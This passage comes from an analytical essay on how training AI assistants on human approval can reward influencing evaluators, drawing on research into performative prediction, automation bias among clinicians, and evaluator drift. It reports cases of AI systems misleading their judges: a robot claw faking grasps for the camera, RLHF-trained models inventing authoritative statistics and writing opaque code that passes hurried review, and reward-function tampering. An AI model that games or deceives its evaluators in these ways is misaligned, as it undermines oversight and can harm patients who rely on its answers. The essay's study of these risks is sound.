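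These diagrams can prove that an incentive is absent, because there can be no effect without a path, but they can't prove that one is present, because an arrow may represent an effect too weak to matter. They also show why health rubrics are a hard case. Every path from the answer to the reward goes through somebody's reading of the answer, so designers can't completely isolate the evaluator from the answer. They need the answer to inform the evaluator without changing the evaluator's standard.

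### What training has to credit

An incentive can exist without a system ever learning to act on it. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call an incentive for a behavior *present* if the behavior would raise the score. They call it *revealed* if the training method would teach the behavior to a learner with enough capacity and experience, and *pursued* if the learner behaves that way. Causal diagrams show only whether an incentive can be present. Whether training reveals it depends on how the training method credits rewards to actions.

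Suppose that an answer costs *c* points in its own verdict, compared with the best ordinary answer, but softens the evaluator so that each of the next *n* verdicts rises by *g*. Many training methods multiply a reward that arrives *k* steps later by γᵏ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. The answer's net credit is then

−*c* + *g*(γ + γ² + … + γⁿ)

If *c* = 0.5, *g* = 1 and *n* = 1, training encourages the answer when γ is above 0.5 and discourages it when γ is below 0.5. At γ = 0, the credit is −*c*, no matter how much the evaluator softens later.

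Training can reinforce this kind of influence only if the answer can affect the evaluator; otherwise *g* is zero. The affected verdicts must arrive while training still counts them, and the training method must credit them to the earlier answer. The policy must also produce such an answer at least occasionally, because training cannot reinforce an answer that never occurs.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study how this calculation depends on the horizon, the number of steps that training counts. They define influence as any change in a person's standard relative to how it would have developed if the system had done nothing. In their example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories and rates the first one he sees at −100, but it converts him, and he rates each later one at +100. Converting him increases the total score once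 training counts at least three steps. They also prove a result for a simple class of settings in which a person's standard can change once and never change back. If the new standard allows a higher average score in the long run, influence becomes optimal over a long enough horizon, because the continuing gains eventually outweigh the temporary loss.

This seems to favor short horizons, but a recommender system scored only on the next click is rewarded for showing clickbait, which gets that click but loses the user's trust later. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

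A short horizon also gives little protection when evaluators read an answer before judging it, because the answer can change the views they judge it by. If Bob gives his score after seeing the conspiracy theory, an optimizer with a horizon of one step still gains a higher score by converting him.

### Frozen models, fresh labels and live feedback

A policy can't change a reward model whose weights stay fixed during training, but that model can still reward the policy for influencing people. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot whose reward model learned the preferences of a user, Charlie, while he endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would encourage those patterns even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them. New ratings might not help, because by then he could sincerely repeat his old preferences. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Physicians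 who label answers for an assistant and also rely on it at work could be influenced in the same way, so their new labels would be weaker evidence that the original standard was right.

Developers may instead collect new labels after each round of training. The annotators then read answers from a policy trained with the previous reward model, and those answers can affect the standards they apply next. But an ordinary training update uses only the current round's scores, so it doesn't reward an answer for making annotators more lenient in later rounds. Whether their standards still shift as a side effect is a separate empirical question.

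Repeated rounds of labeling and training reward influence within a single comparison. If a confident tone persuades an annotator to prefer an answer, the next reward model scores confident answers higher, and the next policy writes more of them. Carroll and colleagues suggest that flattery and deception in chatbots trained on human comparisons may arise this way, because annotators judge each answer after it has influenced them.

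With live feedback, training can also reward slower forms of influence. For example, a hospital assistant might keep learning from the same physicians' ratings. If training counts rewards over the whole working relationship, the assistant can increase its reward by wearing down a strict reviewer in March who then gives higher ratings in April. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximize clicks already have this structure, with users in place of physicians. Each click reflects the user's tastes at that moment, which earlier recommendations may have shaped.

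Live verdicts may also be harder to interpret. In *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, Ward (2022) considers a manipulator that can make a person behave in any way it likes, and whose choice does not depend on what the person wants. The person's behavior is then no evidence of their preferences. This is true even if no manipulation took place, as long as an observer cannot tell whether it did. Real influence is weaker than this, so real verdicts would lose only part of their value as evidence.

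### Influence without intent

Krueger and colleagues tested whether setting γ to zero removes any reward for delayed influence, using a program that repeatedly played against its own previous move. Cooperating lowered its score by half a point in the present round and raised it by a full point in the next, the same values of *c* and *g* as in the calculation above. The program's learning algorithm counted only the present round, and the program almost never learned to cooperate.

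Krueger and colleagues then trained populations of such programs side by side. At regular intervals, they replaced the lowest-scoring fifth with copies of programs from the highest-scoring fifth, which is a standard way to tune training settings. The programs in large populations often learned to cooperate, although each program's own algorithm still ignored the future. Programs that happened to cooperate tended to score better in later rounds, and the replacement step copied them. Another learning algorithm, trained without a population, cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. It usually repeated its last move, so cooperation tended to coincide with the good scores that earlier cooperation had produced.

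The researchers also simulated a news recommender whose suggestions always increased users' interest in the suggested topic. Selection within a population made the recommender more accurate and changed users' interests faster and further. When recommenders of equal accuracy were compared, selection led to extra change only if they were right more than 60% of the time. The researchers built the influence into the simulation, so the experiment shows that selection can amplify influence, but not how strong the effect would be with real readers.

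Developers also apply selection when they train several versions of an assistant, have evaluators try them and keep the best. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats this iteration as another stage of selection on top of reinforcement learning. Developers do this to catch bad behavior, and it can work when they use evidence that training did not optimize. But a version that gradually makes its reviewers more lenient over a month of testing might win the comparison for that reason, even if no training update ever rewarded it for changing their standards.

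### Does a trained system have to want high verdicts?

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) objects to the idea that training on a reward produces a system that wants reward. Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If a trainer presses a button each time a robot puts trash in a can, the robot develops habits related to trash and has no particular reason to care about the button. Training does select for high reward, but it selects equally for everything that goes along with high reward, so selection doesn't show that the system will want reward. Evolution, for example, selected humans for passing on their genes, but most people have other goals.

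In a follow-up essay, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner cites an Anthropic experiment designed to lead Claude gradually into modifying its own reward function. Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. Turner still considers direct pursuit of reward more likely than in 2022, partly because language models already have the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins. One reply to the essay suggests that some models already try to "solve the task" in a sense closer to what training rewards than to what people intended.

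The objection gives good reason to doubt that a trained assistant will inevitably scheme to win over its evaluators. It does not undermine the conditions for learned influence, because none of them requires a motive. If reassuring a physician leads to higher verdicts, then on Turner's own account training strengthens the habit of reassuring physicians. The experiment with Claude is only indirect evidence, since editing a reward function is much more conspicuous than writing an answer that a physician finds reassuring.

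The motive does affect what happens when circumstances change. An assistant with a habit of reassuring physicians may gain nothing from it with a grader that ignores tone. An assistant that pursued high verdicts would look for something that sways the grader. The two might have behaved identically in training. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a later essay, warns that such systems can behave very differently after release. It also acknowledges that the selection model leaves out how a system's motives might change as it reflects on them.

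According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, many current models probably finish training without learning some kinds of cheating that would have been rewarded, because they never tried them. An assistant that acts from habit would have to discover a new way to influence its evaluators by chance before training could reinforce it, but one that reasons about its score could work out the method in advance and use it at the first opportunity.

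## Misleading evaluators about a single answer

In 2017, researchers tried to teach a robot claw to grasp objects using only people's judgments. The claw started out moving at random, and people compared pairs of short video clips and picked the one that came closer to a grasp. According to *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), people saw the scene from only one angle, and the claw learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

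The claw changed what the evaluators saw but not their standard, and anyone standing beside the robot would have judged the attempt a failure. This is the simplest way for an optimizer to influence a verdict, because it needs only one output and works even if training ignores all later verdicts.

### What the evaluator cannot see

Let *s* stand for everything that happened, including the parts the evaluator can't see, and let B(*s*) be its true value by the evaluator's own standard. The evaluator sees only an observation *o*, such as a video clip, and different events can produce the same clip. A careful evaluator will consider each event *s*′ that could have produced it and weigh its value by how likely it seems:

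V(*s*) = Σ P(*s*′ | *o*) · B(*s*′), summed over all possible *s*′

Training on the evaluator's verdicts maximizes the average of V, which can differ from the average of B.

Suppose a grasp is worth 1 and a miss 0, and an evaluator who sees the claw in front of the object is 90% confident that it is a grasp. A policy that tries to grasp the object, succeeds 60% of the time and otherwise visibly misses has a true value of 0.6 and receives an average verdict of 0.54. A policy that only hovers the claw in front of the object has a true value of 0 and receives 0.9. The clips the evaluator saw earlier may have justified their confidence, but training then undermines it by producing more and more cases where they are wrong.

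The same reasoning applies beyond the claw. For any policy, the average verdict minus the average true value equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. If the truly best policy does not earn the highest average verdict, switching to the one that does raises the average verdict without raising the average true value. The gap between them grows, so evaluators must on average overestimate more, underestimate less, or both.

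The claw is a case of overestimating more. Underestimating less can be wasteful, even though it means that evaluators notice more of the good work. A child who has to vacuum the house might follow her parents around and clean whichever room they are in. They see all of her work, but the house ends up no cleaner and she gets in their way.

The formula assumes an evaluator who has unlimited time, understands the task and knows that their view is incomplete, so asking people to concentrate harder would not solve the problem. A physician who grades a health assistant from transcripts has a similarly incomplete view. The sentence "I have checked your medicines, and nicotine patches are safe with all of them" reads the same whether or not the assistant checked anything, so physicians can reward it even when no checking took place.

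### An experiment with hurried evaluators

Lack of time can limit an evaluator as much as a bad camera angle. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of training models on scores that imitate the judgments of people in a hurry.

The study used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and writing an argument for its choice. The 35 evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or college students, had the passage and three minutes to decide which option was right. In the programming task, a model wrote a program, and ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could run it on their own test cases. Evaluators earned more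 for correct decisions and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' replies. For programming, they first observed evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so they rewarded any program that passed the dataset's two easiest tests for the problem. They used the full set of tests, which averaged 34 per problem, to determine whether a program was actually correct.

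The evaluators judged answers to 250 questions in each task. The false positive rate in the table is the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted as right.

| Task and training score | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specialized reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
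| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' true accuracy barely changed. After training with the specialized reward model, evaluators made more mistakes than they would have by tossing a coin. Between 71% and 90% of the evaluators in each setting got worse, so a few gullible people don't explain the result. In programming, evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so laziness doesn't explain it there either.

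The evaluators' comments suggest how the models misled them. Before training, the reading model often supported its wrong answers with irrelevant evidence or argued for both options. After training, it kept to one line of argument and invented statistics that looked authoritative. The programming model wrote more tangled code, so evaluators relied on their own tests instead of following the logic, and wrong programs often passed every test they wrote. One of these programs passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its structure was clear enough for evaluators to find the mistake easily.

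As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on true correctness. Accuracy rose, and the false positive rate increased much less. This suggests that most of the extra false positives came from the imperfect score rather than from reinforcement learning in general. They also tried to detect the misleading programs with a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. Similar probes had been almost perfect at detecting flawed code from a model with a deliberately implanted trigger, but this one did little better than guessing.

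### What the re-examination changed

In *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll went through the experiment's code and found a simpler reason why the reading model had not become more accurate. In training, the code gave the model only the first few hundred words of each story, and it gave the reward models none of the story. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check the shortened stories, and it judged that about 86–88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question.

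A model in this position can only learn to sound right, because it can't learn to answer correctly and its score couldn't reward correct answers anyway. When Chandna and colleagues ran the original code, their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model, this time giving the full story to both the policy and the reward model. This required a newer language model that could take in longer texts. They also had it reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose above 70%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%, the level of guessing. When they shortened the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy dropped back to near chance, but the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell, as it had originally. The newer model or the new instructions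 must therefore have mattered too, but the researchers did not determine which.

In a reply alongside the critique, Wen and colleagues defend the missing story as a deliberate choice. They wanted a reward model with the same weakness as a person with little time, who can't check every argument against a long text. They point out that they never told a model to deceive people or explicitly rewarded it for doing so, and that many companies without the largest computing budgets also shorten their training texts. They accept that people may disagree about where to draw the line between unintended and intended deception.

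The critique does not invalidate the measurements of human evaluators, who had the whole passage and accepted more wrong answers after the model's training than before. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluations, and they reran only one of the study's three settings. In the programming task, they found that the study's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense code. However, they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect there.

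The claim that ordinary training produces these results is now much weaker. The reading experiment shows what happens when a policy cannot find the correct answer and its score does not reflect whether an answer is correct. Chandna and colleagues still accept that optimizing for human feedback can create incentives to mislead. Carroll also worked on the earlier experiment in which chatbots trained on user ratings learned to exploit gullible users.

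The rerun also does not show how convincing the remaining wrong answers were. Suppose evaluators approve 80% of right answers, 30% of wrong answers with a clumsy argument and 60% of wrong answers with a convincing one. A policy that is right half the time gains 15 percentage points of approval by making its wrong answers convincing, and one that is right 72% of the time still gains 8.4 points. Greater accuracy therefore reduces the reward for persuasion but does not remove it. The reward disappears only if evaluators can check the arguments, because convincing wrong answers then get no more approval than clumsy ones.

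Chandna and colleagues let the reward model check answers by giving it the story, which contained the answer. No such text exists for the smoker's question. A physician can check the assistant's answer only against medical knowledge, so the check depends heavily on how well that knowledge keeps the physician from accepting a wrong answer.

### Does expertise protect?

Researchers have tested this mostly by giving clinicians wrong advice and seeing whether they follow it. Making a diagnosis with advice differs from grading an assistant's diagnosis, but both require a physician to notice that a plausible statement is false. Automation bias is the tendency to favor suggestions from automated systems.

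In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting breast images. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but the researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct readings with a correct suggestion | Correct readings with a wrong suggestion |
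|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the cases when the suggestion was wrong. Sánchez (2026) cautions in *Augmentation or erosion?* that real systems make far fewer errors than this simulated one and that no patient depended on the readings. Nobody read the mammograms unaided, so the comparison also combines the benefit of good suggestions with the harm of bad ones. If the most experienced radiologists would have been right 65% of the time on their own, for example, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 20 points instead of 37.

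Other experiments did include unaided judgments. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals, who were significantly less accurate with wrong AI advice than when unaided. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them. The AI's only error on these cancers was leaving them unmarked, so an evaluator may also overlook what an answer leaves out.

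Specialists did better in a study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025). Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) in 20 scans, reading each scan once with AI software and once without it, at least four weeks apart. In ten of the scans, the software had marked at least one aneurysm that wasn't there. The least experienced readers were certain that nothing was wrong at those places in 19 of 30 readings without the software, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The very experienced neuroradiologists were certain in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the software.

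This is a null result, but a study with only three readers at each level of experience could easily miss a moderate effect. The task may also have favored specialists, because a false mark on a scan shows them exactly which vessel to inspect. Even readers who privately resist a suggestion may not give an independent verdict. Two of the radiologists said they would feel compelled for legal reasons to follow up the software's findings even if they doubted them.

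The way advice is presented also matters. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 difficult cases and left GPT-4's mistakes in the advice. Some radiologists received a diagnosis with little or no explanation, some received a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, and others received a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications. A control group had no help.

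When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists gave the same diagnosis 25–31% of the time if it came with little explanation, 30% if it came with step-by-step reasoning, and 63–80% if it was first on a ranked list. These figures include radiologists who would have made the same mistake alone, and the cases GPT-4 got wrong varied by format. Even so, the gap between the ranked list and the other formats is large for a change in presentation. Explanations can also help. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than the control group.

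Knowing about AI's weaknesses may not protect evaluators either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of physicians who had taken a course on using AI. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, the course lasted 20 hours, and the 44 participants then worked through six fictitious cases in which they could consult ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive either correct suggestions or suggestions with serious errors added. Sánchez says the errors affected three of the six cases.

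About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, and those in the group given flawed advice scored significantly lower. The newsletter AI-Rx reports that they scored 14 percentage points below the other group's 84.9%. It attributes the gap to AI exposure, but both groups had access to AI, so part of the gap may come from correct suggestions helping the other group. Everyone had taken the course, so the trial also can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

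Physicians do not automatically adopt what an AI system tells them. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report a trial with 111 specialists and 2,069 patients at two Chinese hospitals. For some patients, the specialists first read a chatbot's report with preliminary diagnoses and suggested tests. The researchers could not reliably tell from the specialists' notes which patients had used the chatbot, and they found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. However, the reports contained no deliberate errors, and specialists spent only about 15 seconds on each, so the trial provides little evidence about how they would respond to a convincing mistake.

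Physicians can also reject good advice. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed difficult written cases with or without access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with access and 74% without, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why access to GPT-4 helped so little. If physicians who grade an assistant are similarly reluctant to accept correct answers that surprise them, training will favor answers that match what they already believe.

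### Honest errors and optimized persuasion

In all these clinical experiments, either researchers had planted the wrong advice or it came from systems that had not trained on the participants' approval. Nothing had selected the errors for getting past a physician. Trusting a system that makes such errors can be sensible if it is usually right. In a Swedish screening trial of about 106,000 women, which Sánchez also reviews, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and were equally good at clearing healthy women.

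Training a model to win approval can raise the risk that an evaluator accepts a wrong answer. Suppose a physician would accept a typical wrong answer about smoking 30% of the time. If the model tries ten wordings of it during training and her verdicts are independent, there is a 97% chance that she will accept at least one (1 − 0.7¹⁰), and training will then make that wording more common. But if she rejects the answer because it contradicts something she knows about nicotine, she will probably reject all ten wordings, and trying more will do little to raise the chance that she accepts one.

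Expertise therefore protects against an optimizer to the extent that it makes experts reject an error however it is phrased. A low average error rate is not enough. The neuroradiologists in the brain scan study may have had this kind of expertise. The radiologists who diagnosed cases with GPT-4 seem to have had less of it, given how much their acceptance of wrong diagnoses varied with the format.

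To measure the effect of optimization itself, researchers need to compare how often evaluators accept a model's wrong answers before and after it is trained on their verdicts. Wen and colleagues made this kind of comparison, but their evaluators were hurried non-specialists, and the score used in the reading task could not distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. In an equivalent test of a health assistant, physicians would judge wrong answers from before and after training without knowing which version had produced each one. None of the clinical experiments did this, so they establish that physicians often accept wrong advice, but not how much more often physicians would accept it from a system trained to win their approval.

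## Changing the standards that evaluators apply

Suppose a physician has read hundreds of an assistant's gentle replies to smokers and now thinks a good answer should not mention lung cancer. Unlike a physician who was misled about a test result, she will not return to her old verdict when shown the facts, because she already knows them. Her case is an example of standard drift, a change over time in the standard that evaluators apply to the same output.

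Drift can also be an improvement. She may have noticed that frightened patients stop coming back.

### Labels that depend on the model

A bank that expects a loan applicant to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to introduce predictions that influence the outcome they are supposed to predict. Machine learning usually assumes that data come from a fixed distribution D. In performative prediction, they come from a distribution D(θ) that depends on θ, the settings of the model in use.

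For a chatbot, the data are evaluators' labels, and D(θ) describes the labels they give after reading model θ's answers. Suppose physicians judge how many sentences of a ten-sentence answer to a smoker should be reassuring. After reading answers with θ reassuring sentences, they prefer 4 + 0.5θ. The developer starts with a model that offers no reassurance and, after each round, retrains it to write as many reassuring sentences as the physicians preferred.

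| Labeling round | Reassuring sentences in the answers they read | Reassuring sentences they then prefer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 7 |

With further rounds, the amount of reassurance approaches 8, where the physicians prefer exactly what they are reading (4 + 0.5 × 8 = 8). Perdomo and colleagues call a model at this point performatively stable, because retraining it on the labels it produces gives the same model. The developer learned the physicians' preferences correctly in every round, and at 8 the model and the physicians agree. Yet nobody decided to double the amount of reassurance, and nothing in the process rewarded the model for changing the physicians.

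The result depends on how strongly evaluators respond to what they read. If they grew tired of reassurance, so that the 0.5 became −0.5, they would prefer 4, 2 and then 3 sentences, and settle near 2.7. If the number were 1 or more, reassurance would increase until it filled the answer. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if changes in the model affect the data weakly enough and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves convergence however the model affects the data, for learning methods whose average error ends up no worse than that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. Neither result implies that the stable model is good.

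A model that accounts for its own influence can shift outcomes further than retraining would. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose the model forecasts a 0.5 + θ chance of heads, and the true chance is then 0.7 + 0.1θ. Retraining settles at θ ≈ 0.22, where the forecast is correct. But the average squared error is lowest at θ = 0.25. The forecast is then slightly too high, but it makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. Retraining an assistant on fresh labels resembles retraining in the coin example. The assistant would have a reason to push its evaluators further only under the conditions for learned influence described earlier, such as training that counts later verdicts toward an answer's reward.

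*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, warns against treating performative prediction as merely Goodhart's law repackaged. In the smoker example, the labels still measure what the physicians prefer, but those preferences change.

In their framework, Perdomo and colleagues assume that a given model produces the same data whenever a developer deploys it. Evaluators can break that assumption if they remember earlier models or use other companies' chatbots at home.

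### Stricter verdicts on unchanged chatbots

Visitors to Chatbot Arena compare two replies and vote before learning which models wrote them. They can choose a winner, declare a tie or vote that both are bad. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analyzed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions did not change. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% over the period, and for the same pair it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose for all fourteen pairs that received many votes in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

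In a simple model of voting, a person rejects both answers when even the better one falls below some threshold. Rejections can therefore rise because voters raise the threshold or look more closely for flaws. They can also rise because prompts get harder, companies run the models differently or the website changes. Chen and colleagues tested these last three explanations. The monthly rise was still 1.30 points on easy English prompts and 1.41 points for date-stamped model versions from OpenAI and Anthropic. Within periods when the voting page stayed the same, it was 1.03 to 2.61 points, depending on how finely they divided the time.

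Nor did a changing crowd of voters explain the rise.

| Votes compared | Monthly rise in "both are bad" (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All votes on the same pair | 1.71 |
| The same voter over time | 1.90 |
| The same voter on the same pair, more than a month apart | 2.30 |
| Newcomers' first recorded votes, by month of arrival | 1.25 |

The site identifies voters by network address, so one "voter" may sometimes be several people. Still, all four comparisons agree in direction. Voters did not become harsher immediately after seeing a strong model, which suggests that any adaptation was gradual.

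The natural explanation is that people got used to better chatbots. A typical model on the site in August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against a typical one from May 2023, yet voters rejected both answers about as often at the end (20.6%) as at the start (19.4%). But the data do not show which other AI systems the voters had used. Model quality also rose at an almost steady rate, so anything else that grew steadily over those months would fit the data equally well.

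The evaluators became harsher, which did not favor the systems they were judging. If better chatbots caused the change, they made it harder for every chatbot to win approval. The study is therefore no evidence of manipulation, but it does show that standards can change a lot in little more than a year without anyone trying to change them.

The ranking of the models was steadier. Among votes that chose a winner, the stronger model's share fell during the first months of the data, when there were few votes, but showed no trend in 2024. Over the same months of 2024, "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month. A pairwise reward model learns only from the difference between two answers, so its training doesn't change if evaluators apply a stricter standard to both. A thumbs-up or a pass on a rubric criterion depends on the standard itself, so the same answer would earn fewer of them in 2024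 than in 2023.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a flat average can also hide preferences that shift in opposite directions in different pairs. The physicians who came to prefer more reassurance changed how they ranked answers, and that kind of drift would distort a pairwise reward model too.

Most of the drift on the website was common to all the models. Of 18 frequently judged models, 17 had a significant rise in rejections, and the average rise across all 18 was 1.40 points a month. For each model, Chen and colleagues estimated the drift from pairs that did not include it and subtracted this from its own results, which reduced the average rise to 0.19 points. Unchanged models can therefore be used to measure drift in evaluators' standards. But the subtraction removes only shared drift, so if evaluators had come to prefer one assistant's style, that assistant's advantage would remain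 in the corrected figures.

### Standards that form during grading

People who grade outputs may start without a complete standard. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "criteria drift" for the way graders' criteria change as they grade. In the study, nine professionals graded a language model's attempts to pick out entities, such as company names, from tweets. Five of them wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had.

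Two participants began by failing any output that included an entity that was not a proper noun. After reading more outputs, they wanted to require only that *most* entities be proper nouns. This change favored the model, since more of its outputs would pass although none had improved. It may also have been reasonable, if the original rule was stricter than the task needed. To stay consistent with earlier grades, one participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they did not think was bad, which worked against the model.

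Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because participants were adapting them to the outputs they saw. If so, a developer cannot rely on experts to finish the rubric before they see any answers.

Experts bring firmer standards to some parts of the task. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) compared five dietitians and five mathematics teachers with ten lay people who had used such services. All wrote criteria after reading only a prompt, then revised or added to them after reading three chatbots' answers. Before seeing the answers, dietitians set limits on added sugar and minimum amounts of protein. Lay users cared more about plain language and clear layout.

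Reading the answers made the experts more critical of some content. One dietitian ruled out the paleo diet and carb cycling after an answer recommended them. But they also turned features of the answers into requirements. Before reading the answers, neither the dietitians nor the teachers wrote any criteria about visual formatting. Afterwards, the dietitians wrote an average of 1.4 and the teachers 1.8. One dietitian read an answer that opened by saying a product was a poor choice, then added a criterion that answers should say right away whether a product is ideal.

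If dietitians began to award points for the bulleted lists a chatbot already writes, its score could rise without changing anyone's view of sugar. The study could not measure how much of the change came from reading the answers, because no group revised its criteria without reading them. Evaluators might have made some of the additions anyway.

Repeated ratings of the same item avoid part of this problem. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas twice, typically about three weeks apart. They included one unchanged idea both times without telling the participants. Its average rating rose by 0.44 points out of 10, which was not statistically significant. Reliability was only moderate (0.586, where 1 means perfect agreement between the two ratings). The weight participants gave to qualities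 such as originality and clarity did not change significantly.

The title therefore overstates the evidence, because the ratings were unstable but the study does not establish that they moved in a particular direction. Zhang and colleagues also tuned an AI system to the first ratings and used it to choose new ideas, which scored 0.29 points higher than the earlier selection. After they subtracted the change in each researcher's rating of the unchanged idea, the gain became a loss of 0.16 (95% confidence interval −0.77 to 0.45). That interval includes the original gain, so it remains unclear whether the system improved.

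Some evaluators may have had no standard to begin with. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that annotators' responses range from genuine preferences to answers with no opinion behind them. When they removed highly inconsistent annotators from their data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. If an evaluator has no settled opinion, an optimizer might only need to supply the cue from which they form one.

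### Training evaluators on purpose

Developers sometimes deliberately change how evaluators judge to get more useful labels. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) tests three ways of doing this. Participants learned the scoring rules of a delivery game and then compared pairs of short routes. People can compare routes by partial return, which is the points collected along the way, or by regret, which is how far the driver's decisions fell short of the best ones available. In a short clip, a driver who stops for a coin may collect more points than one who makes better decisions by heading straight for the 50-point goal. An algorithm that learns from these choices has to assume how people compare routes, and it can draw the wrong conclusions if they use a different method.

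Displaying each route's partial return or regret moved people's choices toward that measure, and so did teaching people to calculate it. Changing the wording of the question had less effect. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices significantly toward partial return, but asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" did not move them significantly toward regret. The groups were small, with ten people in each training group and nine in each wording group.

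The effects were also hard to control. When participants moved on to a different game, training in partial return carried over, but training in regret did not, perhaps because it was tiring. In a version of the game with random teleportation, a question designed to promote a third measure significantly moved people toward regret instead. Conformity did not always help the algorithm either. In one experiment, labels from people trained to use partial return produced worse results than labels from untrained people.

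Evaluators' beliefs about a system can change their verdicts too. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The short road is better for a car that drives perfectly, but a labeler who wrongly assumes perfect driving may train an imperfect car to take that road and drive off the cliff.

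In their experiment, some participants first watched a simulated self-driving car drive safely, some watched it crash, and a control group watched neither. All of them then compared clips of faster and more cautious driving, none of which broke traffic laws. The analysis used 46 people per group and included only the answers they were extremely confident about. People who had seen the crash had a stronger preference for cautious driving than people who had seen the safe drive (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the control group.

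### Teaching or manipulation

A hospital can change its graders' verdicts by training them, and an AI assistant can change them by wearing down the graders' objections. We want to allow the first and prevent the second, so we need a way to tell them apart.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they aim to change how people express preferences without changing the underlying reward function, meaning what people value. Treating every change in values as manipulation would be too broad a test. Most of us would call it education when a physician learns from her patients to care more about their independence, even though her values have changed.

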